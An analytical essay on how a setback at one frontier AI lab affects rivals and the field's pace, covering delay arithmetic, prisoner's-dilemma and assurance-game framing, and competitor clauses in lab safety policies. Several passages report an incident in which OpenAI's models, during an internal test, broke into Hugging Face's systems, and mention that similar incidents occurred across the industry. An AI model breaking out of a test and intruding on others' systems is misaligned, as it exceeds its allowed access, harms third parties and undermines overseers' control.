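# When One AI Developer Is Set Back: Do Its Rivals Speed Up or Does the Field Slow Down?

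## What a setback is and what it can change

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and sometimes one of them falls behind its own plans. It may stop on purpose, a government may hold it up, a model may turn out badly, or the public may lose confidence in the company. People disagree about how its rivals respond. The rivals may speed up and take its customers, staff and lead. They may slow down because they feel less pressure, or the same trouble may affect them too. This matters because a common objection to any one company slowing down for safety is that its rivals would carry on without it.

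The frontier is the capability of the best model any developer has at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A frontier developer, or lab, is a company whose best models are at or near the frontier. A lead is the number of months by which one developer is ahead of the next. A setback is an event that delays a developer or costs it trust.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, top most lists of AI labs at the end of 2026. In late November, Parekh (2026) gave their models the same score, 174, in the newsletter scoreboard *AI* and called the frontier a two-horse race, a description that undersells Google. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that all three companies released new flagship models within ten days of each other that month, and that Anthropic's own table put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of the new Claude on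 one test of automation tasks.

Meta and SpaceX (which has absorbed Elon Musk's lab xAI) come next. Both closed much of the gap in August, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, though a Meta employee told the outlet that the company still felt behind. Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Z.ai, follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was arguing that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the gaps sound small. But Epoch AI, which is not one of the labs, reports a similar gap in its *Data Insights*. On tests of hacking skill, the best model whose weights anyone can download, from Z.ai, matched the scores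 of the best closed models from six or seven months before.

### The stages of building a model

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist gives a deliberately simple account of how a model is made. A developer builds a very large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge, unsorted body of data, and then applies other techniques to draw out what the model can do. In pretraining, which is the expensive part, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over and over. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

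A model that has only been pretrained is not much use yet. Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on its model MAI-Thinking-1 explains that the early stages of training supply broad knowledge but do not settle how the model should behave or work through a long task. Microsoft's engineers follow pretraining with a "mid-training" stage heavy in science, mathematics and code, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Money alone does not speed up post-training (everything after pretraining). Epoch AI, in an analysis of why GPT-5 used less computing power than its predecessor, points out that post-training takes a lot of experimentation and that good data for it take time to design and collect.

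Testing runs alongside training. For Astra, OpenAI describes offline tests, attempts by people inside and outside the company to prompt the model into bypassing its safeguards, and retests of tricks that had worked before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on a Tuesday that training was complete, as TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reported, and the rollout began two days later. Much of the testing must therefore have happened during training. OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations.

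Astra took about eight months from the start of training to release, according to one outside analyst's estimates. The reference page *GPT 6* estimates that training began around January 2026, that pretraining ended around July, and that reinforcement learning then ran, with a two-week break, until release on 3 September. The time after pretraining varies considerably between models. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and was released to the public the following March. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

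Most releases do not come from a full cycle like this. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (Amar Ujala, 2026) counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November 2026, fourteen of them from OpenAI. No company pretrains fourteen flagships from scratch in eleven months. Many of the fourteen must be smaller or further-trained versions of models OpenAI already had.

What a setback can delay depends on when in a model's development it happens. If a lab postpones pretraining, it can keep selling its current products, and the gap appears only when the new model would have been ready, perhaps half a year later. If a lab finishes a model but doesn't release it, customers have to wait, but the frontier has already moved because the model exists and the lab's own researchers can use it. Such models are common. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its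 own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026.

### Four kinds of setback

A *chosen pause* is a delay that a developer imposes on itself. In the clearest recent case, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision.

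An *imposed delay* comes from outside, usually from a government. The American examples from 2026 are partial. The Pentagon has banned Anthropic's Mythos model, and affirmed the ban in early September, according to Semafor. The ban closes off one large customer but doesn't stop any training. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) discusses a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. That plan would go further by delaying releases, but a lab could still keep training models internally unless the rules covered training too.

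In a *technical failure*, a model performs worse than expected. Meta's Llama 4 did, and Mark Zuckerberg responded by overhauling the company's AI effort, investing $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hiring its chief executive to lead the work. A failure can evidently make the developer that had it spend more, so watching only the rivals would miss part of the effect.

A *loss of trust* may leave the technology untouched. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes the head of a technology company on "real concern internally" among researchers at the labs, who had found the problem to be wider and older than they first thought. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, so a loss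 of trust became a chosen pause within about a month. Distinguishing the kinds of setback is still useful because rivals can interpret them differently. They may see one lab's botched model as an opportunity, while a break-in by that lab's agents may make them wonder about their own agents.

### Share shift, rival response and field pace

Arguments about setbacks often confuse three outcomes. A *share shift* is a movement of customers, money, staff or rank from the developer that had the setback to its rivals. A *rival response* is a change in how fast those rivals build models in response to the setback. *Field pace* is how fast the frontier advances, regardless of which developer leads.

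Share shifts are the easiest change to see, and they happen often. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* traced market leadership from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic in well under a year, and found company IT departments avoiding long commitments so that they could switch again. These shifts need not alter field pace. Suppose two labs are exactly level and one of them stops for three months. It loses customers and some of its engineers, while the other lab keeps building at the speed it would have kept anyway. The share shift is large, but the frontier is where it would have been without the stop.

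How rivals respond is harder to establish, because a rival can release a model sooner without building it faster. Competition, notably from Anthropic's better coding models, put OpenAI under severe time pressure before it released GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI responded by doing as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. That pressure changed what OpenAI released, but it is unclear whether it sped up progress at the frontier.

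There is no agreed measure of the field's pace, and the two most striking recent figures each describe one company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the figure deserves some caution. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's record of its models' error in predicting a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. That error has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This does not mean capability is rising seven times as fast,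 since the two scales measure different things. But both figures suggest that the normal pace was itself changing during 2026, which makes it harder to tell what any one setback did.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Some simple arithmetic shows how far one lab's stop can move the frontier. It is an illustration and comes from no published model.

In a simple case, a leader is L months ahead of its nearest rival and stops completely for d months. Capability is measured in months of normal progress, with the leader's level on the day it stops set to zero, so the rival is at −L that day. If the leader had not stopped, the frontier would have reached level d by the end of those d months.

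If a rival keeps its normal speed, the frontier ends up late by the length of the leader's stop (d months) or the length of its lead (L months), whichever is smaller. If the stop is shorter than the lead, the leader is still in front when it restarts, and the frontier runs d months late from then on. If the stop is longer than the lead, the rival reaches the leader's old level after L months and advances the frontier from there, so the delay stays at L months however long the stop lasts.

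If the rival works at s times normal speed while the leader is stopped, and returns to normal afterwards, it reaches sd − L by the end of the stop. The frontier is ahead of schedule only if sd − L exceeds d, or equivalently, if (s − 1)d exceeds L. More generally, the frontier is late by the smaller of d and L − (s − 1)d, and a negative result means it is early.

Two cases, in months, show how much depends on the sizes of L and d:

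| Rival's speed during the stop (s) | Lead of 2, stop of 1.5 | Lead of 1, stop of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 late | 3 late |
| 1 | 1.5 late | 1 late |
| 1.25 | 1.5 late | on schedule |
| 1.5 | 1.25 late | 1 early |
| 1.9 | 0.65 late | 2.6 early |
| 2.33 | on schedule | 4.3 early |

With a two-month lead and a stop of a month and a half, the rival has to exceed 2.33 times its normal speed to bring the frontier forward. Below 1.33 times, its response doesn't affect the frontier, because the leader is still ahead when it resumes work. Anthropic's 1.9-times speedup took a year to appear, and METR attributed most of it to help from AI itself, so it would be surprising if a competitor's six-week pause sped anyone up by more than that. With a one-month lead and a four-month stop, the threshold for bringing the frontier forward drops to 1.25 times, which is much more plausible. A rival that relaxes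 also slows the field most in this case. At half speed, it leaves the frontier three months late instead of one. Speed here means the rate of progress, and a lab that works a quarter harder may get much less than a quarter more progress.

These sums leave out several things that could change the answer in either direction. A lab still makes progress while it postpones pretraining, so it may lose less than d. Outsiders may not know d either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The assumption most likely to mislead is that the rival's normal speed does not depend on the leader. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If followers are fast partly because they can copy or chase the leader, stopping the leader slows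 them too, and a long stop can delay the frontier by more than L months.

A setback at a lab that is not in the lead has no direct effect on the frontier, so it can change the field's pace only through how rivals respond. Meta's disappointment with Llama 4, for example, did not affect the best model then in existence. Other developers might have eased off with one fewer competitor behind them, or carried on as before. But it can be hard to tell which lab is trailing, because models advance in jumps. A lab that looks second on the day of its setback may be halfway through training the next record-holder, in which case delaying it delays the frontier, even though every public ranking puts another lab first.

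## The view that rivals take what a delayed lab gives up

People who run AI companies often say that it would achieve little for one of them to slow down alone, because a rival would take the lead and carry on. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several developers are close together.
2. The gains from leading are large, so the others will not stop just because one of them has.
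3. Rivals can absorb what the delayed lab loses, such as its customers, money and staff.
4. Therefore one lab's delay changes who leads and hardly slows the field.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (an Anthropic co-founder) argue along these lines in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay about recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that designs and builds its own successor. They think this could arrive before most institutions are ready, and they want the world to have the option of slowing down first. They write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. It would change which lab is in front but would not start the wider public deliberation they think is missing.

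These are separate complaints. The one about deliberation would hold even if a single lab's pause greatly slowed the field, since extra time is of limited use if nobody does anything with it.

For a pause to work, several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a lab that kept going while others paused "could inherit the lead".

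### A weak claim and a strong one

The conclusion could mean that the field slows by less than the delayed lab does (the weak claim) or that the field speeds up (the strong claim). Favaro and Clark make only the weak claim. They also warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up, but this could happen even if the frontier advanced more slowly.

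Even the weak claim is not always true. If a leader stops for less time than its lead, and rivals don't speed up enough to pass it, the field is delayed by as much as the leader is. The weak claim holds for longer stops. If the labs are a few months apart, as Amodei says, a leader could stop for a year and delay the frontier by only a few months.

Whether a few months counts as "hardly" slowing the field depends on how much happens in that time. Favaro and Clark report that the length of task a model can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if the frontier were three months behind schedule, the longest tasks models could complete would be about 40% shorter than otherwise. Such a delay seems worth something, particularly if people used the three months well.

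The argument also needs the premise that the rivals' speed does not depend on the lab that stopped, which its holders tend to leave out. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, describes "constant leapfrogging of model capabilities between labs". This supports the first premise. But Levie adds that competitive pressure has helped drive AI's rapid progress, and if he is right, losing a competitor removes some of that pressure. The labs' closeness, which lets a rival take over the lead, may also be why they are all hurrying. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that its racing induces others to race.

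Only the third premise might support the strong claim. A rival that hires the delayed lab's engineers, or raises money that would have gone to that lab, might build models faster than before. But the rival also has to speed up enough to close the gap with the old leader, and extra customers alone will not make it that much faster.

### Why labs say they cannot stop alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day. Willison counts 1,324 signers, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the American government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development,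 but they did not say when anyone should use those tools.

The signers say no lab slows down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma between two labs, each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

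The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma may not be quite right, because a lab in a true prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even after confirming that everyone else had stopped. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause in that situation. If so, it is playing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

The difference affects what a remedy must include. In an assurance game, reliable checks might be enough, because each lab wants to stop once it knows the others have. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, checks must come with penalties. Favaro and Clark seem to have both games in mind, since they also describe an "enormous" incentive to defect quietly.

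In either game, competitive pressure explains why labs don't stop, but not how fast the field would move if one did. The letter's signers are therefore not committed to the strong claim, and are barely committed to the weak one.

OpenAI had reached a similar practical position in June through a different argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a company report in which OpenAI argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". This argument is about who has the right to decide, so a person could accept it and still think that one lab's pause would slow the field considerably. Altman later told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July letter, and thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

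Amodei turned the same reasoning into a plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. In the sequel, Amodei summarises its three steps:

- Companies take in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of an employee.
- Democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together.
- The United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

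Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Separating that step from slowing down makes sense if the argument is right, because a lab can let evaluators in without giving up much of its lead, but it would lose the lead by slowing down unless others slowed down too.

But Anthropic has acted as if restraint by one company can be worthwhile. It has since delayed pretraining on its own, and Amodei says that it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he doesn't make that promise conditional on what rivals do. These statements are compatible with the weak claim, but they would be odd coming from someone who thought that a lone pause always did nothing or made matters worse.

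### The argument about China

The argument changes subtly when the rival is China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected when the White House asked OpenAI to delay the wide rollout of GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models. He wrote that America was in a global race and that the way to win it was to be "pro-innovation". Amodei disagrees with Sacks about much, but he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

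Both are talking about who leads, and neither says that Chinese labs would work faster if American ones slowed down. Also, in this version a country slows down, or at least all of its leading labs do.

If only one American lab stops, the first premise implies that another American lab takes over within a few months, while Chinese developers are still behind. Chinese developers would take the lead only if every American lab ahead of them stopped for longer than the gap between the two countries, which Amodei puts at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. So fear of China is a reason to worry about a long national slowdown, but a much weaker objection to one company's pause. People who use it against both are applying the first premise inconsistently.

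The gap might be smaller than Amodei thinks. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's comparison, in which the best downloadable model was six or seven months behind on hacking skill. If the evaluations are right, the United States has no lead in that field, and any slowdown that bound only American labs would let China go ahead. The export controls in Amodei's third step are partly a response to this problem. They restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, and the more those developers are held back, the more American labs can slow down without falling behind.

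### Competitor clauses in company safety policies

The argument has changed what labs promise to do. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic committed in September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (also reported by Semafor).

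The July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the reasoning more fully. Overall risk depends on several developers. If one of them paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes this has not happened yet. The claim is again about who leads and how dangerous the result would be, and it does not suggest that the field would go faster.

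Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead |
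| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

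"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Anthropic ties it to models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to AI progress doubling in speed, plausibly because of automated research. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is close to a doubling, although the two comparisons use different baselines. The clauses could therefore start to matter fairly soon.

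The first clause fits the calculation of a delay's effect because it commits Anthropic to stop only while stopping still holds the frontier back. A company that accepted the weak claim and wanted to act on it would write something like this clause.

In practice the clause may never apply. Anthropic does not specify how many months would make a lead significant, and it makes that judgement itself. Labs also keep finished models to themselves, so "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one would be hard to find. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close rival is careless, which is the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, and in the July text it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, but neither statement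 commits it to do so.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI could relax those requirements if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

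OpenAI started with a requirement and allowed itself an exception when a rival behaved badly, while Anthropic makes a firm commitment to delay only when rivals are behind or behaving well. OpenAI's clause concerned safeguards, which a lab can weaken without training anything faster. Both companies reason that their own caution does less good when another developer is already causing the danger.

### The charge of self-interest

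This is a convenient argument for a lab to make, because it excuses the lab from stopping. The timing of the June essay made that easy to see. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days earlier, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had also just passed OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. Five days after the essay, Anthropic released two new models. Making the argument had evidently not required Anthropic to give anything up, though the release broke no promise, since it had offered to slow down only if others did.

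Fudan University also cites critics who make a different accusation. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition to protect its position, and Sacks accused the company of seeking government intervention for the same purpose. Both are objecting to a joint pause, and they assume it would work. They give no reason to think that a pause by Anthropic alone would do more than Favaro and Clark say.

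Anthropic has a stake in this argument but could still be right. Whatever its motive for raising the subject, outsiders can check how far apart the labs are, how quickly customers switch, and what rivals did when a competitor stopped. The motive matters more where we have to take the company's word for something, such as whether it still has a significant lead.

Amodei has also asked for rules that would bind his own company. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory third-party testing of models above a certain amount of computing power, and would let the government block the deployment of those that present unacceptable risks. This would be a strange request if he only wanted an excuse. Still, a common rule is the easiest kind of restraint for a leading lab to accept, because it holds back rivals too. Blocking deployment also would not by itself stop a lab from training its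 next model.

A more serious problem is that every leading lab can make this argument at once. Each then carries on because it expects the others to, and the second premise comes true partly because they all believe it. Their usual decision to keep going is therefore poor evidence of what they would do if a leader stopped for a long time and let others verify that it had. Anthropic has offered to pause if its competitors do, which suggests that at least one lab might follow.

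## The views that a setback slows the whole field

There are two arguments that a setback at one lab slows the others. The first is that if labs hurry mainly because their rivals do, a lab that eases off lets its rivals ease off too. The second is that an accident at one lab can make the work slower and more expensive for every lab.

A person can accept either argument without the other, and the two apply to different setbacks. A voluntary pause might relieve pressure without frightening anyone. A break-in by a lab's agents might lead to new rules for the whole industry, while the lab's rivals keep working as fast as those rules allow.

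### Relief of pressure

One argument is that a setback at one lab eases the pressure on its rivals to race. Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports this alongside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing each other to superintelligence. If both men are right, each company is going faster than some of its own senior people think wise, partly because of the other. A slowdown at one should then let the other do testing it already wants to do.

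Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, gives an early statement of the incentives. Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, imagines two players who each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The expected payoffs, with Lab A's first, are:

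| | Lab B builds | Lab B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **Lab A holds off** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

In Grace's assurance game, each lab does best by copying the other. If B builds, A loses six units by building and ten by holding off. If B holds off, A loses one unit by building and nothing by holding off. The labs choose only once, without seeing each other's choice. In the relief argument, a lab can instead watch its rival stop and then decide.

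Grace stresses that her numbers are made up, and the result depends on them. With her payoffs, a lab will join its rival in holding off only if the chance of disaster is above 45%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In Grace's game, a lab that put the chance of disaster near 10% would keep building after its rival had stopped. If the disaster meant a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the same lab would stop. So the result depends a good deal on how much the people running a lab mind the disaster compared with how much they want the prize.

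Zvi Mowshowitz applies the same argument to a lab that speeds up when he complains that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. He was more cautious in June 2024, in a passage that *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* quotes, where he asked how far Anthropic's actions make "the race more on than it would have been anyway", given that the labs also had Google to worry about. An Anthropic employee doubted that they had this effect, but Mowshowitz did not find "none at all" a plausible answer. The pseudonymous poster Roon had said, more colourfully, that Anthropic exists to frighten OpenAI's technical staff.

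The caution about Google still applies, because if OpenAI is worried about two close competitors and one of them pauses, it loses only some of its reason to hurry. But even a partial loss of urgency can matter. In the earlier case, a leader that is one month ahead stops for four months. If its rival works at three quarters of its normal speed during the stop, the frontier ends up two months late instead of one.

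Restraint might also spread through hiring. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies then take more interest in the practice. If good candidates began to ask about slowing down, a rival might slow down in order to hire them, whether or not it was under less pressure. But this is Amodei's account of his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices. Practices that are easy to adopt presumably spread more readily than a six-week delay to a flagship model.

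Rivals also have a financial reason to welcome a slower race. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down suits the labs because each new model costs so much more than the last. Investors could see a path to profit more easily if the labs spent less on racing.

According to the same article, competitors who agree to slow down together could face cartel charges. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Relief needs no agreement, because each lab decides for itself after seeing what the other has done. That makes it one of the few kinds of mutual slowdown that labs could begin without the government's help.

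### Do rivals see a pause and believe it?

Rivals have no reason to relax if they don't notice a slowdown or don't believe in it. They notice products most easily, and Anthropic kept releasing them. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. A sales team at OpenAI would have felt no relief. Only OpenAI's managers could have felt any, by looking ahead to when Anthropic's next model would be ready. Even they might not count the full six weeks, because Amodei says smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

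Training is hard to observe from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The article compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which countries could not detect from a distance. By analogy, rivals could respond quite easily to each other's release dates but would struggle to respond to each other's training schedules, which affect the field's pace more.

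A company can make its claim to have paused more credible in two ways. The first is to make the claim where lying is dangerous. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches is scornful of the pause but accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The second is to allow inspection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI has promised to host evaluators too, so each company could in principle learn from a third party whether the other had really stopped.

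These replies are more convincing about whether a pause is happening than about how long it will last. A rival that wants to spend three extra months on testing needs some confidence that the pause will last that long, but Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to end the pause.

A rival that believes the pause is real may still not slow down. It might treat the pause as a chance to get ahead, a case that appears in formal models of AI races, or it might wait for the other lab to stop first. Import AI (2026) quotes a paper with a model in which, when firms trust each other moderately, quicker detection can make early stopping less likely because firms then lose little by waiting for proof.

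Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the labs to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She argues that many people racing is not evidence that racing is in their interest, and that we shouldn't assume rivals won't change course. This weakens a lab's excuse that it has to race. But it also makes it harder to predict whether one lab's setback would slow the others, because a lab that is sure AI will benefit it won't stop just because a rival did.

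Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the United States to try something like this with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiating hard. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback limits the risk of trying. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, is certain the attempt would fail: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

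### Shared cost

According to the shared-cost argument, a serious accident at one lab may slow rivals that had nothing to do with it, even if they don't want to slow down. They may lose time in several ways, some of which take effect much sooner than others.

A setback at one lab can first slow the others by prompting internal reviews. Labs train similar agents by similar methods, so when one lab's agents break out of a test, managers elsewhere cannot be sure that theirs would not. They move engineers from building to looking for the same weakness, and they may suspend the affected kinds of training until they know whether they have it. Amodei asks for this response when he writes that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in "had happened to them". Such a review could begin within days, without a law to compel it. The delay is shorter than the review itself if a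 large pretraining run can continue in the meantime.

A long investigation into one lab's accident can slow other labs too. Officials will want to know whether the accident could happen elsewhere, and may ask other labs for records and interviews. The people best able to answer are often the ones who build and test the models, so answering takes time away from that work. Cautious lawyers may also advise a lab against releasing anything risky while the investigation is open.

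Regulation can take years, but it applies to every developer of a given type of model, no matter who caused the accident. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable model to help build the next one. He names the break-in as one of two things that convinced him the field must slow down, but he isn't proposing the wait as a penalty for it. Under such a rule, even a lab with a spotless record would go up to three months in each generation without its best model's help. The actual delay would be shorter, since its researchers could keep working with the previous model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days.

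Insurance and capital are the slowest way for one lab's setback to affect the others. An insurer has few AI accidents to price from, so one very large loss could raise its estimate of the risk at every lab. A bank lending for a data centre might also see more risk, because a lab that could have to halt suddenly is a less reliable tenant. More expensive borrowing means smaller or later chip orders, which would affect training perhaps a year or two afterwards. This cost is also the easiest for rivals to escape, since investors who abandon the lab that had the accident may move their money to its rivals. The market's reaction to Anthropic's delay doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's shares rose that day, by about 7% in the morning according to Tech Trenches and by 16% according to UA.News, but index funds had to buy the stock on the same day, and a voluntary six-week delay is very different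 from a disaster.

An accident can also change who is willing to do the work. Grace argues that if the public came to condemn AI progress, this would affect job choices and lab policies as well as laws. Coxon's resignation is a small example, since he said that "Neither company is acting responsibly." An engineer who gives up building frontier models altogether is a loss to the whole field, whereas a move from one lab to another is a share shift.

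If an accident at one lab delays every lab by c months, the frontier is c months late whoever leads, because no competitor can make up the time. An accident at a lab far behind the leader can therefore delay the frontier. Suppose instead that the leader has the accident and stops for d months, while its rivals lose c months (fewer than d) and otherwise work at normal speed. If the leader was L months ahead, the frontier is delayed by d or L + c months, whichever is smaller. For example, if the leader is one month ahead and stops for four months, and its rival loses six weeks to a review, the frontier is delayed by two and a half months, compared with one month without the review.

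This counts only time lost from building, so a rule or an investigation that merely holds up releases adds nothing to the delay.

### Who gets the blame

These views assume that outsiders blame the technology for an accident. They may instead decide that one company was careless, in which case its customers leave, regulators pursue it alone, only its insurance goes up, and its competitors can benefit. Those competitors have a strong incentive to encourage this reaction by telling customers that the accident couldn't have happened at their own companies.

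The best reply is that the labs really are alike. Amodei writes that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. As OpenAI's main competitor, he had a commercial reason to claim the opposite, so the admission deserves some weight. But shared blame also helps his case for rules that cover everyone, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto doesn't single out OpenAI either, and attributes the summer's hacks to either an uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence".

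Even if outsiders do blame the technology, governments may not act. In both the United States and China, fear of losing the race competes with fear of an accident. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times treated the call as an attempt to hold China back.

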